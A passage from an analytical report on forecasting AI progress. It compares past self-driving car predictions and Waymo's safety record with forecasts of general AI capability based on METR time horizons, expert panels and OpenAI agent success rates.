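| 2015 | Complete autonomy in 2017, approval from regulators a year later | 2 years |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | 1 year |
| 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their cars | 2 years |
| 2019 | A million cars that need no one's attention in 2020 | 1 year |

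The predicted wait was never more than two years, although each earlier date had passed or was about to. The 2015 forecast is useful because it has separate estimates for the technology and for regulatory approval, with only a year for approval. Musk missed the date for the technology, so regulatory delay can't excuse the error. Carmakers and Musk also had products to sell and investors to impress, so their dates are poor evidence of what engineers privately expected.

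The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. This format favors cautious forecasters because a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. There was still none at the start of 2026, so the forecast remains technically correct.

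One of Brooks's forecasts looks far too pessimistic. In 2018 Brooks expected that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks replies that these services rely on human helpers, so the technology people were promised has not arrived. That is a fair point about autonomy and cost, but a passenger riding in a car with no driver would probably say that the forecast event has happened.

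### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. So many acquaintances disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% by mid-2017, and less than 50% by 2018.

Most people in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three people Christiano spoke to who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. The skeptics won, because by July 2023 Phoenix was the only clear case and services in San Francisco still had waiting lists.

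In a review of the bets that month, Christiano wrote that 30 to 40% would have been a better forecast on the same evidence. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and the sceptics knew about obstacles they couldn't easily put into words. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier score seems to contradict this, since a 10% forecast scored far better in July 2023. A rough calculation shows that later events support Christiano. It assumes the chance of reaching ten cities was the same in every year after April 2016.

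| Chance of ten cities by July 2023 | Brier score in July 2023 | Median date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | Late 2021 |
| 35% | 0.12 | Late 2027 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 2064 |

Waymo reached ten cities in about the summer of 2026. In July it announced that anyone could hail its cars in more than ten cities, but that count may include Dallas and Houston, where it dropped its waiting lists only in August. Either way, the 60% forecast was nearly five years too early, the 35% forecast more than a year too late and the 10% forecast decades too late. The last error is exaggerated, because no company could have opened in ten cities in the first year or two, and a sceptic would have expected the chance to rise with time. Even so, anyone who gave 10% probably expected to wait much longer than ten years.

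Christiano's new forecast was closer. In July 2023 he gave a median of two and a half years for a driverless car service to reach ten of the 50 largest American cities, or three and a half if it had to cover half the commutes in each city. Reaching ten cities without the commute requirement took about three years. In 2026 he judged that driverless cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

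Christiano's most relevant lesson for reliability is the distinction between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". He thought that outsiders who look at test results greatly underestimate this gap, and that he had done so himself. In 2023 he described the technology and regulation as mature enough for deployment, but said that better technology would speed up deployment significantly. He blamed part of the delay on the pandemic, which hurt the whole ride-hailing business. On this account, most of the seven years went into making the technology capable enough, and other obstacles added some delay.

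### The miles it takes to prove a car safe

Companies would have faced a large barrier if they had had to prove their cars safer than people before selling rides. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. For a company to be 95% confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, the number of miles it must drive without a death is about 3 divided by the human death rate per mile, the same formula that applied to the Utah prescribing pilots. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

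This assumes that nobody dies. Every death raises the requirement.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the cars are no deadlier than people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A company would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure its cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below the human rate. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer.

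Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. When the report appeared, Google's 55 cars had driven only 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries.

Regulators did not require evidence about deaths before allowing driverless taxis. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, long before it had driven 275 million miles, and relied on its own review of the software before release. Most of the miles then came from paying customers. If regulators had required evidence about deaths, no American city would have had driverless taxis until nearly the end of the 2020s, unless companies had run far larger test fleets. The calculation is right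 about what the evidence can show, but a forecaster who treated it as a waiting period would have expected the service far too late.

### What 271 million miles show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

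| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. Waymo's cars had only three serious crashes, so their true rate could be well above the observed one, but even the top of the 95% range, about nine crashes, is about 85% below the human figure. The count also includes crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

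Waymo's table groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a separate death rate. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles the RAND formula requires, and with one death it would be 160 million miles short. The very low number of serious crashes makes a low death rate likely, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to prove it.

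The 82% reduction also depends on a correction for unreported crashes. About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate from roughly 2.6 to 3.8 per million miles. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The average driver is also an easier benchmark than a sober and attentive one. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, and Waymo concedes that good mileage data for sober drivers alone do not exist.

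The choice of human benchmark matters even more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, but the human rates were 6.71 and 1.95.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, found a smaller benefit. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Both analyses found that the cars crash much less than people do, but San Francisco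 had the largest reduction of the three cities in Waymo's analysis and the smallest in the institute's. The institute seems to have counted more minor crashes, since its rate for the same cars is about twice Waymo's injury rate, and the human benchmarks may differ too.

Waymo's benchmark covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and the cities in it get little or no snow. The record also combines miles from many versions of the software, while the RAND formula assumes the car doesn't change. A new version could be worse in some situation, and the combined record would not show it for a while because of the older miles.

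On city streets without snow, the cars now have the reliability they lacked in 2016. Waymo's researchers published their first peer-reviewed comparison in 2024, at 7.1 million miles, so the company could show much of this reliability about two years before it reached ten cities. The delay after that came mostly from having to buy cars, build depots and test in each new place. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on driving software, has said that even Waymo has few cars because they don't yet pay for themselves.

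### Setbacks in 2025 and 2026

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. By law a dark signal is an all-way stop, and Waymo's software includes that rule, but its cars sometimes send a request to a person in a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's explanation, which Brooks quotes, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that replies were delayed. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and the company paused the service.

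This can easily happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every two hours, so eight or nine people can cover the fleet. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Problems that are rare for one car can affect the whole fleet at once, so the average rate of requests is a poor guide to how many helpers the company needs on the worst day. Brooks expects that how often people have to intervene will determine whether driverless taxis become profitable. Gig workers also help, earning around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open.

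Waymo's more serious problems were on freeways. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the fault. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered another construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways from 11 November until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

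Whether the California order counts as friction should depend on whether the cars could do the task at the time. Forecasters who count every official act as friction would include it either way.

| Setback | Ability or friction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cars wait at dark traffic lights | Mostly ability | The cars knew the rule but needed a person to confirm that it applied |
| Cars enter construction closures | Ability | The fault came back after a recall meant to correct it |
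| Car tries to pass a police traffic stop | Ability | The car failed to act on what the officers were doing |
| Recall of nearly 4,000 cars | Ability | The recall took time, but a driving fault caused it |
| California's freeway order | Mostly ability | Lifting the order would not keep a car out of a closed lane |

Waymo's conduct supports the last row. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covers only California. It was the second such halt of the year. If Waymo had thought its cars were ready and the regulator too strict, it would have kept driving on freeways in Phoenix and Miami. It may also have feared similar orders elsewhere, so the halt isn't conclusive. If the order stays in force for months after the cars are fixed while officials review the evidence, that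 delay will be friction.

The same distinction would apply to floods. A car that drives into deep water has misjudged a hazard that most people recognise, which is a failure of ability. If a company suspends rides in rain that its cars can handle, because it can't yet show this to insurers, the cause is friction.

These incidents are consistent with the 82% figure, because they happened mostly on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to an injury count. Injury records reveal this kind of danger only after someone is hurt. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas. But four of the five, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, account for about 97% of the miles in its safety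 record, so the halt affects its main markets.

### Rare cases and what a general model could add

Many of the situations that driverless cars cannot handle are very rare, though construction closures are not. A developer can learn to handle each one by encountering it on the road, but this takes a great many miles. General-purpose models offer another way to learn because they have been trained on pictures and text about situations that no test car has encountered.

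An invented example shows how much this could help. There are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. A car fails half the time in kinds its developer's fleet has never met, and never in kinds the fleet has met at least once. After m million miles, the share of kinds the fleet has not met is e^(−m/10). A second developer starts with a general model that already handles 90% of the kinds.

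| Miles driven | Miles between failures, starting from nothing | Miles between failures, starting from the general model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 million | 54,000 | 540,000 |
| 23 million | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 46 million | 2 million | 20 million |

The general model gives its developer a head start of 23 million miles. If it handled only half of the kinds of situation, the head start would shrink to about 7 million. Both developers would still need to drive, since each further tenfold improvement takes another 23 million miles. The example is also optimistic for both developers because it assumes that one encounter with each kind of situation is enough. Waymo's cars had encountered construction closures in May and drove into another in November.

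One way to bring more general AI into a car is an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Older systems used separate programs to detect objects, predict how they would move and plan a path, and each program passed only a summary to the next. An end-to-end network, trained largely on recordings of good driving, can learn to use details that no engineer thought to put in a summary, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. But engineers find it harder to discover why such a network made a mistake, or to add a rule that it will always follow.

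The other way is to use a vision-language model, a general model trained on images and text together. It can recognise a man in a bright vest waving a flag, and it has learned from text what such a person wants drivers to do. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental model of this kind based on Google's Gemini. It planned a path from camera images alone, but it could use only a few frames at a time and needed too much computation to run easily in a car.

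Large models are hard to use in a car because they take time to answer and draw power from the car's battery. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 33 metres while a model reasons for three seconds. A computer that draws 100 watts uses 1 kilowatt-hour in ten hours of town driving, less than 2% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery, but a 1,000-watt computer would use 18%. Developers can instead distil a large model into a smaller one, as was done in translation with Qwen-MT-Lumen, or run the large model outside the car for advice that can wait.

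### Waymo's claim that there is no shortcut

Waymo denies that general AI progress can replace its years on the road. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the largest models still make things up, and that a car can't retry after a bad answer. Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Thirumalai adds that no model can interpret what the sensors missed. In Waymo's tests, perception was much better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) together than with one of them removed.

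Waymo has an interest in this conclusion because, as Axios points out, the standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the most driving data. Its own history also counts against a strict reading of the claim. It first used many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for green lights, and moved to fewer, larger ones as AI improved, so general methods did transfer to driving. Thirumalai claims that they were not enough without good sensors, detailed maps and a separate system to catch errors. The incidents on Route 101 show that these additions weren't always enough either.

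Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are relying on end-to-end systems that they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Tesla also uses only cameras. It opened a small taxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees in the cars. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla only appeared to be operating a driverless service, and that the success of driverless cars in the United States depended only on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, a distant second. Brooks has been right to doubt Musk's dates, but this is a sceptic's judgement from nearly a year ago, and improvements in general models since then could have changed the situation.

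Even if Tesla succeeds, that might not show that general models supply the missing reliability, because Tesla has more driving data than any rival. It can train on recordings from millions of customers' cars. The network design would have come from outside the field, but much of the network's ability would come from driving data, which counts mostly as own progress in the equation for a field's yearly gain. A company that began with a general model and little driving data of its own would be a much clearer test.

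### What a newcomer would have to show

The view that progress comes from outside the field implies that a newcomer building on general models should be able to run a driverless service with far fewer miles than Waymo needed. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, mostly with a person ready to take over, and it opened its driverless service to the public later that year. If a newcomer did the same after 2 million miles, on streets as hard as San Francisco's, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If it needed about 20 million, general models would have added little.

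The count has to cover every mile of driving data the newcomer trained on, including data it bought or customers supplied. The company would also have to publish how often people help its cars remotely, because a large enough staff of helpers can make an unreliable car look reliable.

Injury crashes are common enough to judge the result in far fewer than 275 million miles. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drove 800,000 miles without one would show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than people. Showing that it matches Waymo's rate of 0.67 would take about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash. A real fleet would have some crashes and so need more miles, but a company with a few hundred cars could cover that distance in a year or two. David Zuby, chief research officer of the IIHS, has praised Waymo for publishing detailed crash data and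 hopes that others will do the same. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a newcomer's cars are reliable or just haven't driven far enough to crash.

If a newcomer succeeded with few miles, advantages from within the field could also explain it. A newcomer in 2027 can hire engineers who gained experience at Waymo or Cruise, buy cheaper sensors and work under rules that regulators wrote for earlier fleets. To separate these advantages from transfer, researchers could compare two newcomers that start at about the same time with similar staff and sensors, where only one builds on a general model. A company could make this comparison more cheaply by testing both designs on recordings of rare situations that neither has trained on, though a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the car.

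## What these forecasts imply for forecasting general capabilities

Forecasts for narrow fields have been wrong in both directions, so they don't show that general AI, which could do most kinds of work, will come later than its developers expect. Commentators who cite Hinton's talk and the missed dates for driverless cars usually do so to argue that it will. Carmakers promised driverless taxis years too early, while the 2016 survey got translation about right but expected machines to match the best Putnam entrants decades too late. Adding five years to every forecast would have made the carmakers' forecasts more accurate and the Putnam forecast less accurate.

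How these fields developed is more useful than the average error, but people draw conflicting lessons from it. Some argue that general progress is easier to forecast than progress in any one field, because general progress transfers between fields. Others expect approval, liability and integration to slow general systems as they slowed specialised ones. A third group replies that capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer) will do the integration and testing themselves, so past delays will not repeat. Forecasts of general progress from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test of all three arguments.

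### Measuring general progress by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

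p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is 2 hours. If b is 0.5 instead, it is only 30 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much a customer can rely on them.

A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

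METR (2026) puts the horizon's long-run doubling time at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth has sped up from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times, which would mean a doubling every 110 days. The horizon's current length is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that other ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If two forecasters both assume a doubling every 196 days but disagree by a factor of 2.3 about today's horizon, they will disagree by only about eight months about when it will reach a given length.

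Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line fitted to the whole history of time horizons combines easy doublings with hard ones.

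### How forecasts of general progress have done

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

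The experts' median forecast was growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. That implies a doubling every 216 days, close to the long-run trend, so the experts had not assumed a slowdown. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, one model achieved nearly all of that growth. The median is almost certainly too low, even though the experts reached it by a method that had worked for years.

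Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January Cotra (2026) forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range from 15 to about 40. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. The February measurement alone was weak evidence, since its 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours included the 6 or so hours that the old trend would have given. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. Of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

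Other forecasters overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. The project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the table lists some of them alongside the 2026 forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Too slow |
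| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February | Probably too slow |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

Overall, the group estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but the group prefers to average over categories because seven of the 15 concern computing power. Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line the group had published, which contained an error.

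These forecasters misjudged the pace of general progress by a factor of perhaps two, in both directions. Their errors were much smaller than the 2016 survey's errors on laundry or the Putnam, but the comparison favors them because most of their forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Experts are much less sure of the pace over longer periods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), a paper on the same panel's first surveys, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance that AI would stay close to its 2025 level.

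### The average task and the last occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. They put the chance that it arrives before 2100 at 80%, which, combined with their forecast dates, implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

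The argument that general progress is easy to forecast does not apply to a milestone like this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes able to do each of 40 occupations at a different date. Forecasts share an error about general progress with a standard deviation of one year, and each occupation adds a separate error with a standard deviation of three years. A forecast for a single occupation is then typically off by 3.2 years, while a forecast for the average occupation is off by only 1.1, because the separate errors mostly cancel. But the definition requires all 40, and the last comes about 6.5 years after the average. The milestone's date therefore depends on the hardest occupation, and nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

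Even so, differences between fields can't easily explain a date as late as 2050. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At one doubling every 196 days, a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is about five and a half years behind. A forecaster who predicts 2050 has to believe that the trend will slow sharply or that some important work does not follow it.

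There is some evidence for the second possibility. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and less well where success takes years to confirm or has no clear definition. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These early results on a few tasks show that ability is low, but not that the trend is flat. If scores on such tasks start to double as they do on other tasks, a forecast of 2050 will look far too late.

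Accurate benchmark forecasts do not settle when AI will reach human level either. Participants in the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks well, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer that 2030 is therefore about right. Participants with later dates had forecast the benchmarks just as well. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about whether those scores measure the hardest parts of work.

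### Success rates inside one company

OpenAI's researchers can give a task to an AI agent without needing a licence, an insurer or a regulator's approval. The company's own figures therefore show what agents can do in real work that lacks most of the frictions found in hospitals.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Approval and liability cannot explain a 54-point gap within one company. The gap comes mostly from what the agents can do, although staff may also describe some kinds of task more clearly than others. A forecast that treats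 "AI research" as a single application averages over these differences between tasks.

EconoTimes also gives success rates grouped by how long a task would take a person. The last two rows of the table are this report's estimates, made by fitting METR's curve to those rates with each time band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
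| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The fit is rough because there are only two points for each month. The 80% figures also lie far outside the range of the data, in the region where Fithian found that task length is a poor guide to difficulty.

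A different calculation gives a similar answer for reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from general benchmark scores that the best models' 80% horizon on METR's scale had reached 26.7 hours by September. That is 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes. When the same models are compared on both sides, the ratio is still 33. Naam concludes that forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which extend METR's trend, greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work.

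One objection is that some of the tasks were impossible, which matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks researchers assign can't be done as described, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%, however short the task. Researchers probably also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. But customers in other industries will also assign unclear tasks, so the low 80% horizon is still a fair warning about how agents will perform in practice. The 50% horizon is the better guide to how fast ability is growing, and by that measure the work inside OpenAI supports METR's trend.

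METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises this reading of METR's graph. METR's human testers, like new hires, know nothing of the project, so they take longer than experienced staff would. Most of METR's tasks are about software, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

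### Can agents remove the frictions?

General agents could shorten some stages of deployment, for example by connecting a firm's old databases or running a hospital's archived scans through a new model overnight.

So far, the agents seem weak at some of the work this requires. At OpenAI they did worst on serving code, which puts a model into use, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. Both examples set a high bar, because OpenAI's serving code has to run a large model efficiently for huge numbers of users, which is much harder than linking two databases at an insurer, and METR's staff specialise in designing tests. Still, a forecaster who expects agents to do integration and validation unaided by 2027 is assuming progress in the areas where OpenAI and METR found them weakest.

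Cost is also an obstacle. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up computing bills of $23,000 a day. A leading laboratory may think that worthwhile, but few other employers would.

Some waiting will remain however good agents become. Counting the cancers that appear between screenings two years apart takes two years, and no agent can produce the court judgments that insurers want before they set a premium. Automated driving, where customers need reliability far beyond 80%, will still depend on miles driven. Agents will therefore probably shorten deployment more where it consists of office work than where it consists of waiting for outcomes.

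### A forecast in three steps

A forecaster can combine these arguments by splitting a prediction about one application into three probabilities: that a system will be able to do the task, that it will pass validation if it can, and that customers will use it widely if it passes. An example is the prediction that by the end of 2031 software will settle more than half of a country's home-insurance claims without a human adjuster. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

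| Step | Fast general progress | Slow general progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches adjusters in a blind test | 90% | 40% |
| Insurers and regulators accept it, given the first step | 60% | 40% |
| It settles more than half of claims, given the second step | 50% | 40% |
| All three steps | 27% | 6.4% |

Fast progress raises the second and third probabilities as well as the first. If the software is good enough in 2028, insurers have three years to test and install it, but if it isn't good enough until 2030, they have one.

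If fast and slow progress are equally likely, the chance of all three steps is the average of 27% and 6.4%, or 16.7%. Averaging each row first and then multiplying gives 14.6%, which is too low because the steps tend to succeed together.

The split also shows which estimate affects the forecast most. The overall chance would rise from 16.7% to 23% if capability were certain in both cases, and to 30.5% if validation were certain instead. For this invented application, a forecaster would therefore learn more by studying insurers and regulators than by studying models. Treating the 90% as the chance that adjusters will lose their work would overstate that chance more than threefold even with fast progress, an error much like the one in Hinton's claim about radiologists.

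The third step is the hardest to estimate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, the economy or culture, because extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph works for capabilities but often fails for the other subjects. Experts also disagree widely about how much AI will be used. The most optimistic quarter of Murphy and colleagues' panel expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

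### Why forecasts for several fields fail together

Suppose the forecaster gives each of five fields a 90% chance of capability under fast progress and a 40% chance under slow progress, so every forecast is 65%. Assume that the fields succeed or fail independently within each case.

| Fields where AI becomes capable | If all five forecasts were independent | If they share the pace of general progress |
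|---|---|---|
| None or one | 5% | 17% |
| Two to four | 83% | 53% |
| All five | 12% | 30% |

A shared cause makes extreme results much more likely, which makes a forecaster's record look much better or worse than it should. Someone who says 65% for each field will have an average Brier score of 0.15 if general progress is fast and 0.30 if it is slow, even though the forecasts are equally reasonable in both cases. The score of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

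Adding fields helps less than one would expect because their results are correlated. With these numbers, the correlation between any two fields is 0.27, so three fields give about as much information about the overall pace as 1.9 independent ones, and five give about as much as 2.4. Even the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey would count for only 3.4. The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably not small, given the evidence from Ganguli and colleagues' work on scaling and the common factor in benchmarks that general progress raises many scores at once. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had correlated errors, as nearly every benchmark forecast was too high.

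Because fields share causes of progress, a result in one should also change the forecasts for others. If software does match insurance adjusters in the example, the chance that general progress is fast rises from 50% to 69%, and the forecast for a second field should rise from 65% to 75%, even before there are any results in that field.

### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters should therefore estimate the pace of general progress before the prospects of a single field. This means writing down at least two cases and naming a public measure, such as METR's time horizon, that will show which one happened. The rule works poorly for a field that no general model has attempted, because nobody can yet tell how strongly general progress affects it. The public measure can also fail. METR warns that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it used until autumn 2026, and each new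 set makes old and new results harder to compare.

Forecasters should check the starting figure before arguing about growth. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours AI would assist in 2030, and showed their panel a current figure of 2%. A later estimate of the current figure was 4.1%. The median answer, 18%, is nine times the first figure but only about four times the second, so panellists who thought in multiples might have answered 37% had they seen the later estimate. The AI Futures Project found that AI's speed-up of research was behind its forecast mainly because it had overestimated the speed-up at the start. Better starting figures often appear only after the forecast, so forecasters should record the multiple they expect as well as the final number.

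Forecasters should also state the reliability that the job demands. A 50% horizon may be the relevant one for drafting code that a programmer will check, but even 80% is too low for settling claims unsupervised. Nobody publishes a 99% horizon, because METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% one in the OpenAI figures, which is a reason for doubt.

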